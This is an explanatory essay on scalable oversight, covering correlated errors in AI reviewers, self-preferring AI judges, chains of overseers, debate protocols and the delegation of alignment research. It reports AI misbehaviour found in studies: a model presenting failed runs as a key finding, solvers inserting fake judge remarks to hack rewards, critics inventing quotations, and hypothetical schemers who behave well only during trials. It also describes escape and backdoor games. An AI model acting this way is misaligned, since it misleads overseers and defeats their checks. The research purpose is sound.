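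A reviewer from a different company was only somewhat less likely to share a model's mistakes. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company shared wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies. Accuracy had a much larger effect, as two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers over 13 points more often than two average models. On the second leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, while higher accuracy added only about 5. On both leaderboards, the strongest models, which people would most want as reviewers, tended to make the same mistakes as each other.

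*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If two models with that accuracy match on 91% instead, they have covered half the distance from 82% to 100%, and a simple version of the measure gives 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

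Some of this overlap may be harmless. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models that both answer it correctly will count as making the same mistake. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6% of MMLU questions contain errors. These errors would inflate the overlap most among the most accurate models. The models in these studies are also old by now, so someone would have to repeat the measurements before applying the numbers to current systems.

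### Reviewers that prefer work like their own

Kim and colleagues also found the examiner's problem in machines when they had leading models mark other models' answers without the official key. Each marker was too generous to weaker models, because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it would have made the same mistake. It was too harsh on stronger models, because it could not credit right answers to questions it had got wrong.

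An AI judge can also give a model higher marks just because the two are similar. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers to 8,707 questions, and the judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, since the models that resembled good judges were often good themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

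More recent systems show a related bias in open-ended work. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and its staff graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that no model met the standard for employees on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. The two newest systems, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but the human graders scored Fable 17 points higher.

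In an earlier round of the same project, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that a reviewer too pleased with its own work would probably miss. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The researchers noticed because they knew how such an experiment should go. They could also tell that the human work was better, which is how they discovered the models' preference for the AI's work. If the AI's work were better than any human's, people could not tell whether a preference for it was justified or biased.

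### Chains of overseers

Another proposal is meant to avoid the need for an equal. People check a system slightly more capable than they are. Once they trust it, they use it to check a stronger system, and so on. Unlike the examiners and colleagues who vouch for a human expert, the reviewer at each step is less capable than the system it reviews.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such a chain would hold. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player whose rating is d points below the opponent's has this chance of winning:

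1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

Equal players each win half the time, a player 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

The researchers measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models answered better. They also had models play four games and rated each model separately as an overseer and as the system trying to get past one. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In a coding game, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects it. In a war game, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. The fourth game was a debate before a judge.

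Separate ratings are useful because a model that is 400 points weaker in general may not be 400 points weaker at catching cheats, since checking can be easier than cheating. But Engels and colleagues estimated that with a general gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed only 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 10.0% in the coding game and 9.4% in the war game, even with the best choice of intermediate steps. The figure for debate was 51.7%, but a judge would get 50% by guessing. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

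A chain of oversight works only if every link does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. The table applies the Elo formula to a gap of 400 points, crossed in one step or in several equal steps. It covers one game in which overseeing is no easier than evading, and another in which the overseer has a 400-point head start over an opponent of equal general ability.

| Number of steps | Each step, no head start | Whole chain, no head start | Each step, with head start | Whole chain, with head start |
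|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 6% | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 36% | 2% | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 44% | 0.03% | 89% | 31% |

Shorter steps make each check easier but add more places where the chain can fail. Without a head start, splitting the gap into steps only makes failure more likely. With a head start, two steps work best, but the chain still fails 42% of the time. For a ten-step chain to be 99% reliable, each step would need to succeed 99.9% of the time. Engels and colleagues point out that American regulators want fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 flight hours.

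These estimates are rough, because the researchers tested only single steps and calculated what a chain of them would do. They also told the models to play the villain, and a system with its own aims may behave differently. Some of the results are encouraging. In Mafia, as general ability increased, the villagers' detection improved faster than the killer's deception. In the coding game, more capable attackers wrote working backdoors more often, but a working backdoor from a strong model was no harder to spot than one from a weak model. People might therefore be able to choose forms of oversight that give the overseer a large advantage.

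Multiplying the chances also assumes that the links fail independently, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real dependencies could make matters better or worse. If every system in a chain overlooks the same kind of flaw, for example, adding links gives no extra protection against it. A dishonest link is worse still, since it might deliberately approve a dishonest successor.

### What theoretical computer scientists are trying

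Human reviewers are already struggling with the quantity of AI-assisted work, even though it is not yet too advanced for them to judge. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. For the 2027 conference, STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC adopted the rules and still lists 1,665 papers. The programme committee has 99 members, so each would have to review about 17 papers for every paper to get a single review. Submissions to ICLR, a much larger machine learning conference, have risen from 12,000 to 60,000 in two years.

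Besides the volume of submissions, the STOC committee was worried that AI tools have made it much easier for people to produce a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or why the problem matters. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Papers carry their authors' names and are public from the start, partly so that reviewers can use AI on them without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it, but all listed authors must be human and take responsibility for the paper.

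Authors must also send in a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the work. They can use AI to make the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers need not watch it, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* permit them to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This rule makes more sense as a way of ensuring that somebody can answer for the paper, which Koskinen thought scientists needed from one another, than as a way of finding true theorems. A good talk doesn't prove that the theorem is true, since a person can fluently explain a flawed argument. And if an AI system found an important proof that no one could yet explain in half an hour, the rule would make it harder to get the proof accepted.

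The committee calls these rules experiments and will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to judge them. FOCS, another leading theory conference, is still deciding how to change its reviewing, and Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are asking researchers for their views in *FOCS community survey*.

Some researchers have come to understand an AI system's work after it was finished. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin studied OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about problems that are hard to solve even approximately. She worked with GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who first proposed the conjecture. Aaronson says in *Podcast about the Topic* that she now probably understands the proof as well as anyone, and she has explained it to other specialists. So people who had not found a proof could still become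 competent to review it, though it took some of the field's best researchers, and they used an AI system from the company whose proof they were studying.

Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, writes in his 2026 post *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he often asks AI models to try to prove things. When one produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't count their agreement as independent confirmation, because the models' errors are correlated.

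### Objections that a person can confirm

Idrissi's practice points to the best case for AI review. Readers have to trust a reviewer who only approves a paper, but they can check a specific objection themselves. If a reviewer writes that line 40 of a proof applies a theorem about finite groups to an infinite group, readers can look at line 40, whether or not the reviewer is biased, has the same maker as the author or was lucky. FutureHouse used an AI agent in its check of Humanity's Last Exam, but the case against oganesson depends on published chemistry that anyone can look up.

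This kind of review can also work when the reviewer is less capable than the author. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, and across 12 pairs the stronger model improved more when the two were less alike, so the weaker models' answers evidently contained something the stronger ones could learn from. A developer who wants good reviewers might therefore train one on different data, or accept a somewhat weaker model because it makes different mistakes. The developer can also reward a reviewer for finding faults, not for approving work. The reviewer will then probably raise many bad objections, but people can reject those as long as they can check them.

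Before the 2026 conference, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors a tool based on Google's Gemini that looked for technical mistakes in their papers. The authors were well placed to judge whether the mistakes it flagged were real, since they knew their own arguments.

A review that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Suppose each of five AI reviewers catches half of all serious flaws. If their failures are independent, together they will miss only about 3% of those flaws. But suppose a fifth of the flaws are invisible to all five, and each reviewer independently catches 62.5% of the rest, which is still half overall. Together they will then miss about 21%, and adding a hundred more reviewers like them will hardly change that.

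People can estimate a reviewer's blind spots without being its equal by planting errors, as Schroter and colleagues did with the BMJ's referees. For example, they could take a long proof that a kernel has accepted, alter one step so that the kernel rejects it, translate both versions into ordinary mathematical prose, and see whether the reviewer notices the difference. Idrissi argues that audits should continue even after a system has earned a good reputation, because it may behave differently after an update or on a new subject. Planted errors could be part of those audits. However, people can plant only the kinds of errors they think of, and a superhuman system may make other kinds.

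## Can a less able judge get correct answers from a more able adviser?

A colour-blind man has two balls that look alike to him. A friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He cannot see whether she is right, but he can test her. He shows her a ball in each hand, then turns away and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He then shows her the balls again and asks whether he swapped them.

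A friend who sees the colours will be right every time, while one who cannot tell the balls apart has to guess, with a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of being right ten times in a row. If the man gave her claim even odds beforehand, ten correct answers raise the odds to 1,024:1, even though he cannot see the colours himself and had no reason to trust her.

In what computer scientists call an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover, however clever, should be able to convince the verifier of a false one except by rare luck.

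The test with the balls works because the man's choice is random and secret. If his friend could see him make the swap, or if he swapped every time, she could pass without seeing any colours. He can check each answer without understanding colour, because he knows whether he swapped the balls. But he learns only that his friend can tell the balls apart, perhaps by a scratch on one of them rather than by colour.

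Nobody has a test this clean for most of the questions people would ask a superhuman adviser, such as which treatment a patient needs. Researchers in scalable oversight, who study how a weaker supervisor might judge the work of a stronger AI system, have therefore looked for substitutes, such as bringing in a second adviser.

### Two advisers and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game with four steps:

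1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making statements to support their own answer or attack the other one.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.

Debate is zero-sum, and training reinforces whatever behaviour wins. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer and the judge may ask questions.

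Goldman thought a listener could learn something from watching two experts argue, but he knew that the better talker might be wrong. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the stronger claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, both sides do best by being honest.

In a debate, a liar has to defend every part of an argument, while an opponent needs to find only one bad part. Suppose an argument has a million steps and one is false. The honest debater says which half contains the false step, the liar splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds a single step is left, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge needs to check only that step.

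*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. One AI system writes a large piece of software, and another objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first system traces through the function to show that it works. The second replies that the trace relies on a library function that behaves differently than the trace assumes. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A human can look up the version number without having read the software.

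The judge still has to get that last question right. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that in some debates a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer. This could easily happen if the argument came down to a point on which most people's intuitions are wrong.

### A flaw that nobody can find

The honest debater also has to know where the false step is. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people, mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Barnes reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could build an argument so large that the opponent knew it contained a mistake but couldn't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

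The standard example concerns prime numbers. Before September 2026, nobody knew the factors of RSA-896, the challenge number that Weis factored with Claude. A quick test could still show that the number was not prime, because such tests detect that a number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater could have claimed at the time that it was prime, divided all the possible factors into ten ranges, and said that none contained a factor. The opponent would have known that this was false, but would have had to say which range contained one. A wrong choice would have lost the debate, because the chosen range really did contain no factors. Choosing reliably would have required about as much computing as the factoring later took.

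A judge cannot treat an argument as sound just because a capable opponent failed to refute it, since a liar could then win by making an argument enormous. But if the judge rejects all unrefuted arguments, an honest debater whose case is long and difficult will lose. One earlier solution required debaters to write out their whole argument in a form that a human could judge, but this gives up the main advantage of debate, that the judge needs to look at only a small part of the argument.

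### Putting probabilities on the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different game, in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One player, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into a few subclaims. The other player, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim into smaller ones. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a human can judge. The prover scores points for being right about whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low.

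In the prime number example, the estimator can say that the number is certainly not prime and that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor. These statements are consistent, since exactly one range contains the smaller factor and nobody, including the prover, knows which. The range the prover picks probably contains no factor, in which case the estimator's 90% was too low by only ten points. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the estimator gives each part a 99% chance of containing no factor and is probably wrong by only one point. The prover therefore gains very little from the obfuscated argument.

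The main theorem shows that if the prover's answer is wrong, an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep it from gaining on average, even when neither can find the flaw. If the answer is right, the prover can win, but only on the assumptions that it can answer every subclaim that might come up and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims do not add up to a large doubt about its conclusion.

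Stability is measured by a number, ρ. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose a debater argues that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. A 1% chance of each study being wrong therefore creates at most a 4% chance of the conclusion being wrong, so ρ is 4. If an argument instead needs all of its 100 steps, a 1% chance of each step being wrong could in the worst case make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100.

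This restriction is sensible for claims that rest on a lot of imprecise evidence, and proof assistants can handle many of the long chains of exact reasoning that it excludes. But some correct arguments will lose. The honest prover's guaranteed score also shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper. It is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels, so with ρ = 4 and three levels it is 1/256. A reward that small could be hard to distinguish from noise in training. The theorem also assumes that the human answers the final question correctly.

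The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors found it and fixed it by changing the definition of stability. The revision is dated July 2026.

### Do people judge better after a debate?

Early experiments gave debaters an advantage over the judge by letting only the debaters read a long story. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about such stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested longer debates between people, who could quote the text and take questions from the judge, and found that debate worked better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues reported gains with AI debaters in 2024. The same year, a study led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind tested debate on tasks where the judge could see everything the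 debaters saw, and debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly. Some of the earlier success must have come from debaters supplying evidence that the judge lacked. Kenton's tasks are the closer comparison for superhuman AI, because its supervisors might have all the evidence and be unable to interpret it.

The best recent evidence about human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it funded early research into them and gave up. People recruited online chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence. Some of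 them then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. All the participants then chose again.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Correct after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
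| Began correct, then changed to the false statement | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Began wrong, then changed to the true statement | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Average confidence, before and after (out of 100) | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

After a debate, judges who had been wrong were about three times as likely to switch answers as judges who had been right, so their changes of mind depended partly on which answer was correct. After a consultancy, both groups switched about equally often, and confidence rose more than after a debate. Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did much the same when unsure of the answer.

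These samples are small. With 92 judges, an accuracy of 57.6% is compatible with a true figure of about 47% to 67%, so it isn't clear that people who read a debate would do better than a coin toss. Accuracy changed by 19 points more in the debate group than in the consultancy group, but the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 36 points. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

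The comparison is also harsh on the consultant, who argues for a false answer about half the time and so represents an adviser whose honesty the judge knows nothing about. A usually honest adviser would have raised the judges' accuracy just by being persuasive.

Results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this might be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already and had little to gain. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and did so more often when their own answer was right.

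### What an AI judge needs from a critic

People cannot judge every answer an AI system gives during training, so developers already use AI models for much of this work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate makes such judgments more accurate, but did not train any model on the results. A stronger model answered 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, a critic of equal strength said whether it agreed, and a weaker model decided whether each answer was correct. The comparison was consultancy, in which the stronger model defended its answer without a critic. This version of consultancy is fairer than one with assigned positions because the model argued for an answer it had chosen itself.

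The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. The score averages the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything does badly. In one of these pairings, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers it was judging, solved 62.5%.

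In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge stopped checking. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised the critic's words as testimony instead of testing them as claims. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Because the critic's lack of advantage and the judge's failure to check occurred together, the experiment also can't show which matters more.

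The critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit, and later rounds of argument added nothing. This suggests that debate may help mainly by giving the judge a specific objection. If so, a person supervising a superhuman system would need a critic that can find objections the person can test.

### Training advisers to win

All of these experiments used models without further training. Training is a harder test because it rewards advisers for whatever the judge approves, including answers the judge approves by mistake. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (2024) that this could make a model more convincing without making it more correct.

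In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed the same thing with an AI judge and tried to prevent it with debate. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure what happened.

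When the judge saw only the solution, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to insert remarks written as if by the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it checked less and less.

The researchers then added a critic, which earned whatever reward the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The critic raised the peak modestly, but it also kept accuracy near that peak as training continued. This stability matters because developers who don't know the right answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, and so would not know when to stop training.

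Kenton and colleagues also tried telling the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. They consider this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one that had been told to.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. With no length limit, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also stops it from fully explaining subtle mistakes. When they weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate in this case, unlike in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues. The two results don't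 necessarily conflict, because the critics in that experiment had not been trained to win.

In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned very slowly, although the same model could learn to tell good solutions from bad ones. This is some evidence against the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Debate improved training in this study, but only after considerable adjustment, which was possible because the researchers could see the true accuracy. On a question that no human could answer, they would not have known that the critic was winning with false objections.

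### Checks by people who make mistakes

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) try to put people who question a single AI system in a position closer to that of the colour-blind man, who never has to decide which of two speakers sounds more convincing. They call the goal verifiability without transparency. The person cannot see how the system works and counts only their own checks as evidence, however eloquent the system is.

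In the main example, an AI system draws up a conference schedule and reports that it contains no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, then picks requirements at random and compares the relevant entries with the original records. If the list has J requirements and the schedule contains a conflict, each check has at least a 1 in J chance of exposing it, whatever the system reports. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails, and accepts it only after enough checks have passed.

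Classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes mistakes, but people do. Suppose that in 5% of rounds the colour-blind man misremembers whether he swapped the balls. A friend with perfect vision would pass all ten rounds only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). He could allow her one apparent mistake, which would raise her chance of passing to 91%, but a friend who was guessing would then pass about 1% of the time, up from 0.1%.

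Errors can also let a false claim through. Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out properly, and c the smallest chance that the person does so. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

1 − c(1 − q)

For a schedule with 100 requirements and one conflict, q is 0.99. If the organiser does 90% of checks correctly, a false claim has up to a 0.991 chance of passing each one. Reducing the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5% would then take more than 300 checks. But if the organiser did get one check in ten wrong, and each mistake could make them reject a good schedule, they would almost certainly reject a perfect one long before finishing.

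Random checks are weak here because the mistake is in one place. The strongest interactive proofs avoid this by spreading any mistake so widely that almost every check touches it. For example, an AI system might claim to have multiplied two large matrices, which are tables of numbers. A reviewer can toss a coin for each column of the claimed product and add up the columns that come up heads. A short calculation on the original tables gives the correct sum. If even one number in the product is wrong, the two sums differ at least half the time. Using assumed figures for human effort and error, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such checks would miss a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time. A person who spent the same total effort multiplying the tables in full might miss one 6.2% of the time, because the longer calculation gives more chances for error.

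Nobody knows how to spread the mistakes in a medical diagnosis or an economic forecast in this way. An organiser can at least list everything that could be wrong with a schedule. Someone questioning a superhuman doctor could confirm that a cited test result exists and matches the doctor's account, but might not know what else to ask.

Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their method on people, but they ran looser simulations in which one AI model questioned another, without the random checks that their guarantees require. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the verifier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover on 198 graduate-level science questions. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without change and 15% of its wrong ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer and exploit the verifier's weakness, it succeeded in 9% of cases.

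They then used 513 much harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Haiku now accepted 25% of the correct first answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval no longer indicated that an answer was right. A stronger verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioned GPT-5.5 on the same exam and still accepted correct answers twice as often as wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have challenged only the claims it partly understood. A person questioning a superhuman adviser would be tempted to do the same.

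## Can people delegate AI safety research to systems whose work they cannot judge?

AI developers may soon rely on advice they cannot check when deciding whether the next AI system is safe to use. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A leading proposal for aligning systems far more capable than humans is to give AI agents a growing share of this research as they improve. AI systems would then be the experts, advising people about systems much like themselves.

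The main reason to delegate safety research to AI is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that AI labour could greatly speed up work on making AI more capable while safety work is left to a small number of humans, who work more slowly. Unless the safety problem turns out to be easy, developers would then have to hold back on capabilities for a long time, and he doubts that they will.

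The stakes are much higher than in most dealings with experts. A patient who believes a bad dentist gets unnecessary fillings, but a developer who wrongly believes a system is safe might release one that people can't control. Just as a dentist can gain by recommending a filling, an AI system with aims of its own might gain by declaring its successor safe.

### Seven perpendicular red lines

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people will mostly fail at delegating alignment research to AI because they don't know enough to be good clients. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) starts from a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. On a flat sheet of paper, no more than two lines can all be perpendicular to each other. The expert tries to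 explain that nobody could do the job, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

When a client cannot judge an expert's work, an honest expert may guess wrongly at what the client wants, or the two may wrongly believe they understand each other. A less honest expert may deliver something that looks right and hide the problems, which Wentworth presumes is lucrative.

Wentworth's example from AI involves an early language model that only predicts what text would come next on the internet. The model proposes a plan, and somebody asks it whether people will be happy with the outcome. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, just predicting text. The boss decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that the answer is only a prediction of text, not a forecast of whether people will be happy. Wentworth expected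 at least 30% of the people who hope to outsource alignment research to spot this mistake, but he thought the mistakes made in practice would be subtler.

He considers the video too optimistic in one respect, because the client has already found a real expert. Someone who knows nothing about a subject is at least as likely to hire another ignorant person, or a charlatan who is happy to dismiss the problems. He quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who described what he called the design paradox in *Great Hackers* (2004). If a company's managers have no taste, they will struggle to make its products beautiful by hiring a great designer, because "how are you going to recognize a good designer?" Graham thought portfolios and prizes were little help, since prizes depend largely on fashion and connections.

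People who train a model on their ratings of its answers are in effect hiring an expert. Raters who can't tell expert work from confident nonsense will reward both. They may never notice this mistake, and Wentworth thinks failing to notice it is worse than making it. Engineers usually improve a product by finding and fixing its faults, but a client who believes the work is good won't see anything to fix.

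### The eight-year-old's new chief executive

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, described a similar predicament in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). She asks the reader to imagine being an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to help. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make. The many applicants include saints, who want what is good for the child; sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term; and schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

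The child could ask the candidates to explain their plans, but wouldn't know which plans were good. If the child chose the candidate whose decisions most resembled their own, the company would be run either as an eight-year-old would run it or by a schemer who had pretended to think like the child. Giving each candidate a trial period and keeping the one who did best would not rule out a schemer, because a schemer who wants the job will behave well during the trial, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly during emissions tests.

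In Cotra's analogy, the child sees no CVs and cannot check references. A real heir would have trustees, auditors and courts, and could ask other executives about the candidates. These sources of help fill the role of C in Hardwig's chain, and the child's situation is hopeless largely because Cotra has removed them.

That makes the analogy too harsh for current AI systems, whose work human experts can still review, but more accurate for a superhuman one. The analogy also assumes that some candidates are schemers, which is disputed. Cotra reports that optimists often expect AI systems to behave more like tools than like employees with long-term plans. Some also expect that developers could reward one system for reporting another's misconduct. Pessimists reply that schemers would gain more by cooperating with each other. Wentworth's argument doesn't assume any schemers, since his clients can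 go wrong even with an adviser that has no hidden aims.

### How much does a client need to know?

A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay objects that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If people could recognise only the ideas they might have had themselves, someone who solved the alignment problem would be no better at convincing others than a crank with a false solution. The reviewer doubts that this is the case, and the history of science supports that doubt. Many physicists who could not have invented relativity came to see that it was right. Similarly, the Yang–Mills committee could tell that OpenAI's theorem was slightly too weak, although it had not been able to find the proof itself.

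Wentworth accepts that a client who knows somewhat more will usually do somewhat better. For example, a boss who had thought about ways that AI can go wrong besides deception would have been more likely to question the model's answer. He also sees some value in better tools, and describes a bomber whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land because its lever looked just like the flap lever beside it. Attaching a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever solved the problem. But whoever designs such a fix has to know which mistake to prevent, so somebody still needs the expertise.

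Another reply is that laypeople often hire experts with good results, as when hospital trustees hire surgeons and city councils hire bridge engineers. But the trustees rely on examiners and other surgeons, and everyone can see whether the bridge stands. Graham thought that good programmers could recognise each other, though only by working together. When he first met Trevor Blackwell, whom he later considered a great programmer, he took him for an idiot and tried to get him out of the office. The design paradox is therefore less absolute than it sounds, but Graham overcame it because he was a programmer himself.

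These replies show that a client can often recognise a good idea, but they are much weaker evidence that a client can tell when the work is complete. In a later exchange about Carlsmith's essay, Wentworth remarked that if an AI researcher names a key idea that a paper lacks, he can usually confirm the gap, but if the AI says nothing is missing, he can't confirm that.

When a review finds no faults, a client who knows less than the reviewer cannot confirm that it missed nothing important. This problem is especially serious in safety research. Suppose an AI system proposes ten ways to make training faster and overlooks an eleventh. The developer can test the ten and misses out only on some extra speed. If the system lists ten ways in which a new model might be dangerous and overlooks an eleventh, the developer can deal with all ten and still release a dangerous model. Calling the model safe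 implies that the list leaves out no important danger, which a developer who knows less than the AI system cannot confirm.

### Research that people can evaluate

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because his first goal is more modest. He wants an AI system that people can use safely and that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such a system could then help with the harder problems, and he doesn't assume that humans must judge the work of a superintelligence. He also distinguishes three kinds of alignment research, and thinks that whether people can evaluate the research depends on its kind.

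| Kind of research | Example from AI safety | How people can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | Reducing how often a model cheats on coding tasks | Measure the rate again |
| Ordinary empirical science | Explaining what happens inside a model when it answers a question | Repeat the experiment and test what the explanation predicts |
| Conceptual research | Working out how a future system might come to deceive its developers | Think and argue about it |

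When researchers try to improve a number, they can see from the result whether they have succeeded. Empirical science requires more judgment, because someone has to decide whether an experiment was worthwhile and what it means. But scientists have a good record of settling such questions, since they can run further experiments and, in some fields, check the mathematics. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is like empirical science in this respect, and so about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology.

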